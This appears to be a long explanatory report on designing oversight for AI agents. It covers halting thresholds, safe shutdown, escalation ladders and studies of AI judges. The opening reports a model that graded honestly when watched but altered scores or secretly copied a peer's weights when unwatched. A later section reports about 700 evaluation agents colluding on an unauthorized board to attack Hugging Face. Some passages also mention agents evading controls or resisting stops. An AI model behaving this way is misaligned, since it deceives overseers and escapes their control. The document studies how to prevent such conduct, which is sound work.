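In one set-up, which is close to peer review, the researchers asked a model to act as a critic and grade its peers, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). In some cases it appeared to grade accurately when it believed people were watching, and altered the scores or secretly copied the peer's weights when it believed they weren't. Dawn Song of Berkeley, who led the research, told Fortune that the instructions hadn't mentioned protecting the peer. The model had learned about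 their relationship from documents it read during the task.

If peers are inclined to protect one another, their flags are stronger evidence of harm than their silence is of safety. Suppose a peer flags 10% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones, and 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. A flag then raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 9%, while silence lowers it only to 0.09%. An operator could reasonably take such a peer's objections seriously and give its approvals almost no weight.

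### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the incident in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, published an independent investigation in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought these agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers.

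The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. If any of the other 500 or so agents objected, that didn't prevent the attack.

If each agent's decision to join had counted as a vote to proceed, about 58% of the 1,200 agents would have voted in favour. But they were working under the same evaluation and exchanging messages, so their decisions were far from independent. The majority is therefore much weaker support than it would be under the jury theorem, where a majority of that size among 1,200 independent voters would be very unlikely to be wrong.

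OpenAI hadn't set up these agents to review one another, so the incident is better evidence against relying on agents to check each other spontaneously than against giving a peer a specific reviewing task and a separate channel to a supervisor. It still shows that adding agents can add participants in misconduct, and that agents can spread a bad plan on a message board as easily as a warning.

### When a lone peer knows something

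Even when the monitors agree, a system should not automatically ignore peer agents, because a peer may have information that no monitor receives.

Suppose the peer agent began using one of the forty branches for its tests on Tuesday. On Wednesday it objects to the deletion, while five monitors that see only the command and the supervisor's request don't object. A majority rule would let the deletion go ahead by five votes to one. But the monitors' votes aren't five separate reasons to think the branch is idle, because only the peer has any information about whether it's in use.

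The peer's objection could still be wrong, or the peer could be protecting its own work at the expense of the task. If it had an unconditional veto, a mistaken belief about one branch could hold up the whole clean-up. It is better to require the peer to give a reason that someone else can check. It should name the branch and say when its tests last used it, so that a program neither agent controls can check the claim against the server.

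The check takes little effort compared with the work it might save. It also makes the peer's motives less important, since a peer can be right or wrong about a fact whether it is biased or honest. If the server confirms that the branch changed on Tuesday, the monitors' five verdicts are no reason to delete it, because no monitor took the change into account.

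## When should a disagreement halt the agent?

Checking the server or getting an answer from the supervisor takes time, and meanwhile the agent has to stop or carry on. A default-to-halt rule stops the disputed action, or the whole agent, until someone resolves the dispute. Halting sometimes makes sense even when the action is probably harmless, and sometimes doesn't when it is probably harmful.

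### The halting threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the disputed action is harmful, *H* the harm it would do and *D* the cost of a needless halt. If the agent goes ahead, the expected loss is *p*·*H*. If it halts, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)·*D*, because the halt is needless only if the action was harmless. Halting is therefore better if

*p*·*H* > (1 − *p*)·*D*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*·(*D* + *H*) > *D*, so the agent should halt if

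*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

Suppose the agent wants to edit a settings file whose old copy is kept in the project's version history. A bad edit would take the supervisor 5 minutes to undo, while a needless halt would take 10 minutes of her time because she has to stop her own work to read the request. The threshold for halting is therefore a 10/15, or 67%, chance that the edit is bad. If the agent instead wants to delete forty branches, and one of them may hold the only copy of a colleague's week of work, a bad deletion would lose 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes. The threshold falls to 10/2,410, or about 0.4%.

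Under the earlier assumptions, an action that a monitor has flagged and a supervisor has approved has about a 16% chance of being harmful. This is well below the threshold for the edit and far above the threshold for the deletion, so the same disagreement should halt the agent before the deletion but not before the edit. The earlier estimates for rarer and more common harm, 1.8% and 65%, lead to the same decisions.

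| Action | Harm if it is a mistake | Cost of a needless halt | Threshold | Halt at 16%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file with a saved history | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 67% | No |
| Delete the branches for good | 2,400 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.4% | Yes |
| Delete them, with a backup that takes 15 minutes to restore | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 40% | No |
| Delete them for good, where a halt stops all the agent's work for eight hours | 2,400 minutes | 480 minutes | 17% | No, but only just |

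These costs are invented, but an operator needs only a rough estimate of their ratio. At a 16% chance of harm, halting is better when the harm would cost more than about five times as much as a needless halt.

A backup changes the decision because it makes the deletion reversible. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt machines and AI systems, proposes keeping some actions reversible by delaying when they become final. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, and a server could keep deleted files recoverable. Perez would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait, and exempt those where waiting is itself dangerous.

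A threshold of 0.4% means accepting many needless halts. In the example, 240 of them cause as much loss as deleting one week of work, so an operator who wants to minimize the total loss should accept up to 240 to prevent one such deletion. The supervisor may disagree because she bears the loss from the halts while her colleague would lose the work, so someone responsible for both of them should set the threshold.

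The formula also assumes that a halt prevents all the harm and causes none itself. Both assumptions can fail, depending on what the halt does.

### Five responses that people call a halt

| Response | What stops | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the action | That action | The agent, by a safer route |
| Hold the action | That action, until a verdict arrives | The agent's unrelated work |
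| Pause the agent | The agent's next steps | Its subagents and any jobs it has scheduled |
| Stop the agent and all its subagents | Every agent working on the task | Commands they have already sent |
| Undo | Nothing, since it reverses earlier actions | Effects outside the system, such as emails |

Refusing makes sense when another route would give the supervisor most of what she wants. For example, the agent could delete the copies on her own machine and leave the server alone. If she needs the server's branches deleted, the agent had better hold the command rather than refuse it, since a check may clear it within minutes.

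Pausing the whole agent makes sense when the dispute is about its plan or its honesty, because its other actions are suspect too. If the flag concerns only the deletion of the forty branches, pausing the agent mostly delays its other work. In the table of thresholds, stopping all work overnight was slightly worse than letting the deletion go ahead, and holding only the deletion was clearly better than either.

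Subagents, which an agent starts to do part of its work, can be hard to stop because one may never receive the message. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a worker that has lost its authority over a task without knowing it and keeps sending commands. The remedy is a number that increases each time the task is reassigned. Every command carries the latest number its sender has, and the server rejects any command with an old number, so the stop works even if the worker never receives the message. Commands with the current number must still pass the usual checks.

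The same principle applies to a single refusal. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the action, from an effective gate, which controls whether the action can run. A monitor that only writes "halt" in a log provides an advisory review, so it doesn't stop the agent.

Undoing an agent's action can overwrite newer work, and it requires a backup that the agent couldn't reach. In a database incident Jarmak describes, the agent's permissions covered the recovery data as well as the original.

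### When no verdict arrives

When a monitor crashes, times out or returns something unreadable, a fail-closed system, such as Claude Code or Codex, refuses the action, while a fail-open system lets it run.

Railways adopted a fail-closed rule in the nineteenth century. If a train stopped on the line, the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book told the guard to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rails. The driver of a following train had to stop when he set one off. If he then received no other signal, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal. Perez notes that a breakdown in communication therefore meant "stop" by default. This makes sense because an accident that creates a danger may also prevent anyone from warning of it.

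Silence from a crashed monitor is weaker evidence of harm. If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, a missing verdict may leave the probability of harm at about 0.1%, which is below the 0.4% threshold for halting the deletion. But the system can usually query the monitor again. If a second attempt takes only ten seconds, the threshold falls to about 0.007%, so waiting is worthwhile even for an action that is very probably harmless.

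If the monitor stays down all day, a strict fail-closed rule would stop every action that needs review, including trivial ones. It would be better to let the agent continue with easily reversible work and send the rest to the supervisor. A bulk deletion on a shared server is riskier than a typical action, so it probably still warrants ten minutes of the supervisor's time. Letting it through unreviewed would also give anyone who could crash the monitor a way to bypass it.

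### Working while a verdict is pending

If the system holds only the deletion, the agent can do other work in the meantime, but some of its later steps may depend on the branches being gone. Suppose it planned to create a new branch called "release", and one of the forty already has that name. The agent has to wait to create the new branch, but it can still fix a spelling mistake in the documentation.

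A reasonable rule is to let the agent take only steps that would make sense under either verdict and that someone could easily undo. The agent should leave alone anything the arbiter needs to examine. If it tidied up the forty branches while the monitor was checking their dates, it would change the evidence. It also shouldn't announce the deletion to the team, since a colleague might act on the news.

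The agent could prepare the dependent steps in a separate copy of the project where the branches are already deleted. If the arbiter allows the deletion, this saves time, and if not, the operator throws the copy away. However, the arbiter may feel pressure to say yes if a large amount of work is already finished. Limiting how far the agent may work ahead would reduce that pressure.

After a long hold, the system should check the branches again before the deletion runs.

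### What process plants mean by a safe state

Operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a fixed order until it reaches a safe state, where it can remain stable without anyone's help. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so an abrupt halt may cause the explosion or toxic release it was meant to prevent.

Perez describes the layers that protect an industrial plant. First, an operator responds to an alarm. If that fails, an automatic system of sensors, logic and valves shuts the process down once a measurement crosses a set limit. Relief valves and physical containment come after that. In a common design, the plant is fail-closed, meaning that a loss of power or signal also drives it towards its safe state.

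The automatic system needs a rule for conflicting sensors. Many plants fit three sensors for the same quantity, such as the pressure in a tank, and shut down, or "trip", when two of the three exceed the limit. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real dangers and raises a false alarm 1% of the time, independently of the others:

| The plant trips when | Missed dangers | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| Its only sensor exceeds the limit | 1% | 1% |
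| Either of two sensors does | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two sensors do | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two of three sensors do | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Two-out-of-three voting reduces both kinds of error, and the plant can keep running safely when one sensor fails. Engineers can program the system to count a dead sensor as a vote to trip, so either of the other two can then shut the plant down. An operator with three similar monitors could copy this by counting a monitor's timeout as one flag instead of halting the agent immediately.

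The comparison with pressure sensors is limited because the sensors all measure the same thing, and an engineer has already decided what reading is dangerous. Monitors of an AI agent often have correlated errors, and a two-out-of-three vote could still overrule the one peer agent that correctly reports that a branch is in use.

Staff at industrial plants have also explained away real alarms. At DuPont's La Porte site in 2014, alarms showed high pressure during a release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic gas. The staff blamed a familiar problem with condensed liquid in the pipes, and four workers died. A supervisor who has dismissed forty false flags from a monitor could easily dismiss a real one too.

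For an AI agent, the safe state depends on the task. If it stops after deleting 17 of the forty branches, the remaining 23 are intact, and a list of the 17 is enough to resume the deletion or restore the branches. If it stops halfway through moving a customer database, some new records may exist only in the old system and others only in the new one, and each new order makes the split worse. The operator needs to decide in advance at which points the agent can stop.

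A controlled shutdown of a coding agent might go in this order:

1. The system stops accepting new actions from the agent and its subagents.
2. It finishes or reverses any operation that would be dangerous half-done.
3. It cancels scheduled jobs and unsent messages.
4. It saves a record of completed and unfinished work where the agent can't change it.
5. It revokes the agent's access to the server and other services.

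If the system revokes the agent's access before reversing an unfinished operation, it might no longer be able to reverse it. But if the agent is flagged for evading its controls, giving it more time is riskier than leaving the operation unfinished, so the system should revoke access first. Machinery standards similarly distinguish a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, from a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power.

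### The case against halting by default

A halt can be more dangerous than the action it interrupts, because a stopped system may not be in a safe state. In July 2013, a railway engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He set too few hand brakes, so the train also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed, and the air pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town, derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people.

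To include this risk in the threshold, let *S* be the expected damage from the stop itself. The agent should halt if *p*·*H* > (1 − *p*)·*D* + *S*. Suppose a monitor flags a half-finished database move. The chance of harm is 16%, the harm would be 600 minutes of work, a needless halt wastes 10 minutes and an abrupt stop does 180 minutes of damage. The left side is 96 and the right side is about 188, so stopping immediately is worse than continuing. If the agent can reach a safe point in two minutes, it should stop there, because *S* would be close to zero.

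Frequent halts can also lead people to turn the protection off, as some Codex users did when they tired of approval prompts. An operator can include this risk when estimating the time lost to a needless halt. Suppose one needless halt in 50 leads a supervisor to disable a monitor that would have saved her team 20 hours. That adds an average of 24 minutes per needless halt, raising the time lost from 10 minutes to 34. The threshold for halting the file edit rises from 67% to 87%, and the threshold for halting the deletion rises from 0.4% to 1.4%. A contested flag at 16% still justifies halting the deletion. The objection is therefore strong against halting for every flag, but weak against halting for irreversible actions.

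Stopping an agent at one point may also leave its work running elsewhere. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agentic system: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies often control these places. If the model stops producing output, commands it has already issued may still run. If the agent loses one tool, its program may retry or use another. If the operator shuts down the program's server, someone can start the program again elsewhere. Cutting the power may destroy the logs, and it doesn't undo anything the agent has already done.

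Taking away the agent's permission to delete anything on the shared server would help with the forty branches, because it blocks the command whichever tool or subagent sends it. Perez points out that a model's output becomes an action only through ordinary software, so revoking a password or closing an account works whatever the model produces. Revoking the agent's access won't cancel a deletion request that the agent has already passed to another program with its own access.

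These objections are reasons to stop as little as possible, at a point where stopping is safe, and at the place where the action would take effect. None of them is a reason to let a disputed, irreversible action run.

### Why stops fail

Perez argues that talk of a "kill switch" makes stopping look like an engineering problem when it is also an institutional one. Few stop mechanisms are simpler than an escalator's, yet in February 2026 riders at a station near Boston spent more than twenty minutes walking past a man caught in an escalator without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The same escalator trapped another rider in July, after a publicity campaign, and someone pressed the button within about two minutes.

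He analyses any stop along four dimensions, which for the forty branches look like this:

| Dimension | What it asks | The forty branches |
|---|---|---|
| Technical affordances | What is it possible to stop, where and how quickly? | The server can refuse the deletion but can't restore a branch without a backup |
| Interruption authority | Who may stop what, and against whose objection? | Any overseer may pause the deletion |
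| Epistemic triggers | What evidence justifies a stop? | A contested flag, if the deletion is irreversible |
| Epistemic standing | Whose knowledge counts? | The overseers', but not that of the colleague who uses a branch |

The last row shows a gap in the example, because the colleague knows better than anyone whether her branch is in use, but the system gives her no way to object. Perez finds the same gap in AI law, which relies heavily on what the regulated companies know and gives bystanders almost no role in stopping an AI system. In the example, notifying everyone who has worked on one of the forty branches would partly close the gap.

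He also gives six scenarios in which a stop fails:

| Scenario | Why the stop fails |
|---|---|
| A trading agent sells its owner's investments faster than she can read the confirmations | It acts too fast, and reversing the trades is slow and costly |
| An agent lets a connected oven overheat while only a child is at home | The child has no account, and the oven has no manual stop |
| An agent diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants to its own computing | Halting the agent doesn't bring the water back for days |
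| A system gets past a safeguard on a powerful model and uses it to cause a catastrophe | The evidence may be hidden, and the system may resist |
| A widely used assistant drifts beyond its task in small, reasonable steps | No single step justifies a stop |
| A pilot continues an unstable landing approach | The pilot could abort and should, but only about 3% of such approaches end that way |

A well-chosen threshold would help little in most of these cases, because the people involved lack the time, means or evidence to apply it. The drifting assistant is a case of safety drift, so a monitor also has to apply the threshold to the whole run.

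### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He took 1,480 incidents from the May 2026 version and set aside 80 to develop rules for classifying them. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. He settled their disagreements by a procedure he had fixed in advance, judging some of the cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

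| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in 80% of the incidents. In 340 of these 972 cases, a stop was available but unused. In the other 632, one could have existed but didn't. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of those 632 cases, and technology in 126. For agentic systems, by contrast, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

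The 80% figure doesn't mean that four out of five harmful AI systems are beyond anyone's control. The database collects things that went wrong, so a stop that prevented a harm is unlikely to appear in it. Some of the harms were also over in an instant, and withdrawing the product afterwards didn't count as a stop. The data contain no needless halts either, so they can't show whether systems should stop more often.

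The coding was uncertain too. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 80% of cases on what stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. He also checked 24 of the harder cases where the models had agreed, and changed five. The large share of legal gaps, 80%, depends partly on a rule that classed deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. One tie-breaking rule settled 78 cases on this basis, and reversing them would lower the share to between 68% and 77%.

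Stops were more common for more autonomous systems, at 18% for systems that weren't agentic, 23% for those that assisted a human decision and 32% for agentic ones. Perez warns that autonomy was among the least reliable things the models coded. There were only 120 agentic incidents. Most of the 30 with missing technology involved vehicles or robots, and six involved software agents. These incidents are too few to estimate how often an operator fails to stop a coding agent, but they support testing the stop before relying on it.

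### Laws that require a stop but not a restart

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, concern an AI system in operation, and the other four concern suspending a service or someone's use of it. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying a model's development or release, but not for halting a model already running.

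The EU's AI Act comes closest to the idea of a safe state. Article 14 requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system in one, but the Act doesn't define the term. These duties won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

None of the forty instruments fully specifies when a stopped system may resume. Even the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 that would let the government order a shutdown, sets no conditions for restarting. Perez contrasts this with aviation. After two crashes, the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 before anyone had established the cause. It set no date for the aircraft's return and didn't wait for the accident investigations to finish. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections every aircraft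 needed before flying again.

Something similar happened with AI in June 2026, although no law required it. Anthropic withdrew its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a US government directive. It restored access in stages after training a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that the government had cited.

### What a restart should require

The threshold for halting also applies to restarting. The agent may resume the disputed action when the probability of harm falls below *D* / (*D* + *H*), or about 0.4% for the permanent deletion. Another approval may not be enough, because even approval from a supervisor who has read the flag might leave a 5% chance of harm on the figures used earlier. A server check that caught 99% of harmful deletions and passed all the harmless ones would reduce the chance of harm from 16% to about 0.2%, which is below the threshold.

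This applies to a dispute about facts. If the dispute is about authorization, a specific answer from the supervisor settles it. The agent should restart only after the reason for the halt is resolved. Waiting, or a promise from the agent to be careful, doesn't resolve it.

Someone also has to establish where the work stopped. Jarmak describes a worker that completes an action and crashes before recording it. A replacement that relies on the record will repeat the action. Repeating a payment is harmful, while deleting a branch again is usually harmless unless a colleague has since created a new one with the same name. Each action should carry an identifier so the receiving system can detect a repeat. The person restarting the agent should check its record against the server and account for its subagents and scheduled jobs.

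How much must be done before work resumes depends on what was halted. A held file edit needs only a decision to allow or reject it. Restoring access to an agent paused for evading its controls requires finding the cause, correcting the problem and testing the correction. If a different person takes over in the meantime, they need the reason for the halt and the conditions for lifting it in writing.

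A restart can also begin with the least risky part of the work. The supervisor could first release the branches that nobody has changed for a year and whose contents exist elsewhere. The supervisor could also have the server keep a recoverable copy of each for a month. The branch that the peer agent used on Tuesday would stay on hold until that agent's tests no longer need it.

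## How should a dispute be escalated, and to whom?

While the deletion of the forty branches is on hold, someone has to decide whether it can go ahead. An escalation ladder is a fixed order of arbiters for such decisions. Each arbiter has a time limit, and a dispute not resolved within it passes to the next arbiter.

### A ladder for the forty branches

| Arbiter | What it can decide | What it receives | Time limit | If the limit passes |
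|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same monitor | Whether to withdraw its flag | The command, the date of each branch's last change, and a list of work that exists nowhere else | 1 minute | The independent reviewer takes over |
| An independent reviewer | Whether the factual concern is right, and which branches to take off the list | The request, the command and read access to the server | 10 minutes | The supervisor takes over |
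| The supervisor | What her request covered, and whether to override the flag | The flag and its reason, the results of both checks, the exact list and the likely cost of a mistake | 4 working hours | A second person takes over, who can refuse the deletion but can't say what she meant |
| Someone who didn't give the original approval | Whether the supervisor's override stands | The same record, with her reasons | 1 working day | The server's owner takes over |
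| The server's owner | Whether to allow the deletion, refuse it or change the rule | The full record, and replies from colleagues who use the branches | 2 working days | The command lapses and the branches stay |

The time limits are invented and suit a clean-up that can wait for days, but an agent repairing a security hole would need much shorter ones. A missed deadline never counts as permission. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a cloud provider's guidance for companies that run agents, similarly recommends that a timeout bring in a second reviewer or lead to a safe default.

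A second look by the same monitor is useful only if the monitor gets new evidence, such as the dates, and one second look is enough. If the monitor rereads the same text and reaches a different verdict, the operator learns only that the monitor is unstable, not anything about the branches.

The independent reviewer should be a different model that doesn't work on the project, and it should reach its own view before it sees the monitor's. It can do more than allow or refuse the command. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six other options: pause the agent, escalate, narrow its permissions, modify the action, defer it or roll it back. In the branch case, the reviewer could modify the command by removing a branch that changed on Tuesday.

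AWS recommends that a request for the supervisor's review include the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run. The agent's reasoning should probably come last, so that it doesn't reassure the supervisor before she has checked the facts.

Her informed override normally ends the dispute. But someone else must confirm it if the reason for the flag still stands and the harm would fall on other people, partly because she may be defending her earlier approval. The dispute goes to the server's owner last, because the owner has authority over everyone's branches.

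Suppose the monitor flags the command at ten on Wednesday morning. After receiving the dates, it clears 31 branches that nobody has changed for a year. The independent reviewer finds that eight of the other nine contain only work that also exists elsewhere, and the ninth has new work from Tuesday. By 10:15 the supervisor has a message that names the shared server, lists the forty branches and points out the one with new work. She replies at noon that she did mean the server and that all forty can be deleted. The agent deletes 39. Her override for the last branch goes to the team's lead, who asks the colleague working on it and decides to keep it until Friday, without needing to involve the server's owner.

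### What should trigger escalation

An arbiter can settle a factual dispute alone if its check brings the probability of harm below the halting threshold. For the permanent deletion, the threshold was about 0.4%, and an automated reviewer often cannot guarantee a probability that low. With a backup, the threshold was 40%, so the reviewer could usually decide without the supervisor.

AWS sorts actions in advance by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run without review, medium-risk ones run with a notice to the operator, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for human approval.

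When correctors disagree or an arbiter is unsure, the decision needs another check, but not necessarily by a human. If two monitors disagree about an edit that takes five minutes to undo, asking the supervisor may waste more time than a bad edit would.

A question of authorization should skip the automated arbiters and go straight to her.

### Tiered Agentic Oversight

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for medical questions that escalates cases through tiers of AI agents, rather than calling in a human only when the automated arbiters are unsure. The three tiers are modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. Each agent returns a risk level from low to critical, a confidence between 0 and 1, its reasons, and a recommendation on whether to escalate. A case goes to the next tier if any agent in the current tier recommends escalation or the tier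 agrees on it. The next tier can refuse the case and send it back with feedback. A final agent combines all the opinions.

When the system asked for human review, its agents tended to be more confident than usual. They rated most cases with a confidence above about 0.9 as high or critical risk. This makes sense because the confidence score measures how sure an agent is of its risk rating, though Kim and colleagues call the pattern counterintuitive. An agent that is 95% sure a case is critical has a good reason to involve a doctor. The researchers had also partly built the pattern in by instructing the agents to escalate when they were unsure or when the risk was high.

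A rule that escalates disputes only when a monitor has low confidence would miss cases where the monitor is sure that something terrible is about to happen. A minor action that a monitor is unsure about can go to another monitor, but a serious risk should go to a person however confident the monitor is.

The system did better than the alternatives on four of five medical safety tests. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 62.0% on triage decisions, compared with 57.1% for the next best method. Removing the lowest tier hurt its safety score the most. Putting the strongest models in the lowest tier and weaker ones above worked almost as well as using the strongest models everywhere. This makes sense because the upper tiers can't correct a mistake in a case that never reaches them. An escalation ladder for coding agents has the same weakness, since an arbiter won't see a harmful deletion unless someone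 flags it.

Six doctors also reviewed the system's handling of 20 triage cases. Their average ratings were moderately reliable on whether human oversight had been necessary (0.61, where 1 is perfect), but not on whether the final recommendation was appropriate (0.26). So people may agree that a case needs a human without agreeing on what the human should decide. Doctors' feedback raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%, though with so few doctors and cases this is weak evidence. None of the tests involved an agent acting on a computer system.

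### Escalation with a statistical guarantee

If an automated arbiter is to decide when it is confident enough, its confidence has to mean something. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to choose the threshold for AI judges that compare two answers and predict which one people would prefer. The judge decides a case only if its confidence is at least *λ*. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger judge, and if no judge is confident enough, the system abstains. The aim is to choose *λ* so that

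P(judge agrees with humans | confidence ≥ *λ*) ≥ 1 − *α*

where *α* is the largest acceptable rate of disagreement. To find *λ*, the researchers start with a very strict threshold and lower it step by step. At each step they use several hundred examples with human labels to calculate an upper bound on the disagreement rate, and they stop before the bound exceeds *α*. The guarantee can still fail if the examples happen to be unrepresentative, but the probability of this is at most *δ*, which they set at 10%.

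They also needed a better measure of confidence, because judges overestimated how often people would agree with them. Their method shows the model sets of examples of several annotators' choices, has it predict the answer from each set, and averages the predictions. Confidence is low when the predictions differ.

The researchers aimed for 85% agreement on conversations with chatbots and repeated the test 1,000 times with different random splits of the data. Their system met the target in 91% of the runs and decided 63.2% of the cases. GPT-4 handled only 17.5% of those, and cheaper models did the rest. GPT-4 met the target in only 0.1% of the runs when the researchers took its own probabilities at face value. People also disagreed more about the cases on which the system abstained. On average, 81.5% of human annotators agreed with the majority on those cases, compared with 90.2% on the ones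 it decided.

These models are now old, but the method works with any judge. The harder problem for an agent's operator is that the method guarantees agreement with people, who may be wrong. The testers in Anthropic's study approved 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands, so a monitor calibrated on approvals like theirs would let dangerous commands through. The labels used for calibration should come from careful reviews or known outcomes. Because harm is rare, even a monitor that allows everything would agree with careful reviewers nearly all the time, so the operator also needs a separate test on disputed or harmful actions.

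Strict targets also take a lot of data. Even if the judge never disagrees with the labels, *n* examples can only rule out disagreement rates above 1 − *δ*^(1/*n*). With *δ* at 10%, 15 such examples show that the rate is below 15%, but it takes 575 to show that it is below 0.4%, the threshold for the permanent deletion.

### Choosing the next judge

A ladder should send the dispute to a judge who can add something. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, measure this by the value of adding judge *j* to a panel *S*:

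*g*(*j* | *S*) = *R*(*S*) − *R*(*S* ∪ {*j*})

*R* is the average squared difference between the correct label and the panel's estimate of it, so lower is better. The researchers estimate *g* on a small labelled set. They add a judge to the panel if it improves the result overall, use it only for certain kinds of cases if it helps only with those, and leave it out if it adds nothing.

On a test of recognizing unsafe answers, this method used an average of 2.29 judges per case and had an error of 0.1094. Using all seven judges reduced the error only slightly, to 0.1069. On a test with deliberately misleading answers, the method was right 73.3% of the time with about 3.5 judges, while a simple panel of all seven was right 66.9% of the time. But on one test of preferences between answers, the full panel had a lower error than the smaller selection, 0.0201 compared with 0.0291.

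The researchers also added four exact copies of one judge to the pool. Their method ignored the copies, while a jury that weighted judges by reliability got worse because it counted the same opinion five times. Correlated monitors cause a milder version of this problem.

The system must choose the next judge based on information it has before calling that judge, such as an existing disagreement between two monitors. It can't use the correct answer, although a researcher might use that to sort cases afterward.

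### When recent trouble should bring in a human sooner

The trigger for escalation can also depend on how the run has gone so far. An agent that misreads one file may base its next few actions on the mistake, so a dispute after several recent errors deserves more attention than the same dispute when there have been few.

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. Suppose an agent normally has 0.1 incidents an hour, and each incident adds 0.3 to the rate, a boost that halves every hour. If one incident happened an hour ago and another has just happened, the rate is 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.55, more than five times the normal rate.

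The researchers tested whether incident history helps predict errors. They fitted models to recorded coding sessions from five projects, then tested them on 78 other sessions, which contained 52 incidents. The model that included incident history predicted the timing of incidents better than one without it, and also better predicted failures in a separate set of 950 agent runs. The researchers call these analyses exploratory, and their labels for the coding errors are provisional.

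They then trained a policy in a simulation to decide when a human should take over, how carefully the human should check the work and when the agent should resume. The simulated score combined progress, risk and the burden of supervision. When the agent started in control, the learned policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the agent in control throughout. When the human started in control, the policy scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for leaving the human in control throughout.

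The right amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When the agent started in control, the human was in control 0.9% of the time if each incident had half the normal effect on later ones, 46.4% at the normal effect, and 73.6% at one and a half times the normal effect. Raising the human's fixed cost from 75% to 125% of its normal level cut the human's share of the time from 76.0% to 13.7%.

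The simulation assumes that checking reduces later incidents, so it can't show how much checking helps in practice. It also models gradual handovers, not emergency stops. An operator could still apply the idea by sending disputes directly to the supervisor for a few hours after a cluster of incidents, then returning to the normal escalation ladder after a period without incidents.

### NASA's separate line of authority

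An arbiter whose bonus depends on the work finishing on time isn't independent. NASA addressed this problem after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven. The accident board recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for technical requirements and any exceptions to them. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) reports that the board also wanted NASA's headquarters to fund this authority directly and give it no responsibility for the programme's schedule or cost.

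NASA now has separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. Their power comes from the agency's Administrator, as a project manager's does, but they have their own funding and report through a different chain. Under NASA's 2008 *Waiver FAQs*, a project manager must either accept an authority's directions on its own requirements or ask for a review at a higher level. A dispute between the two chains then goes to the next level in each, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*.

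Any individual can also file a formal dissent. In a governance handbook with a stated expiry date of January 2025, NASA (2020) set out the steps:

1. The dissenter asks for the disagreement to go on record.
2. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons.
3. They present the case together to the next level of management.
4. If the dissenter isn't satisfied, she can appeal level by level, as far as the Administrator.

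A manager who rejects a dissent has to explain why to the dissenter and to higher-level managers. Someone who disagrees with a decision can also support it fully and not file a dissent.

The joint statement of facts would help in the case of the forty branches because it separates the dates, which nobody disputes, from the question of what the supervisor meant. The duty to explain would also help, since a monitor's rules can't improve if nobody records why people override its flags. But NASA's steps set no time limit for each level, and an escalation process for agents needs one.

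Hyde and colleagues also describe "churn", which happens when nobody uses the process. Its most common form is a disagreement that keeps distracting people after the decision because no one has filed a dissent. A peer agent that keeps sending messages about a branch could cause the same trouble, so it should be able to raise its objection once and get a final ruling.

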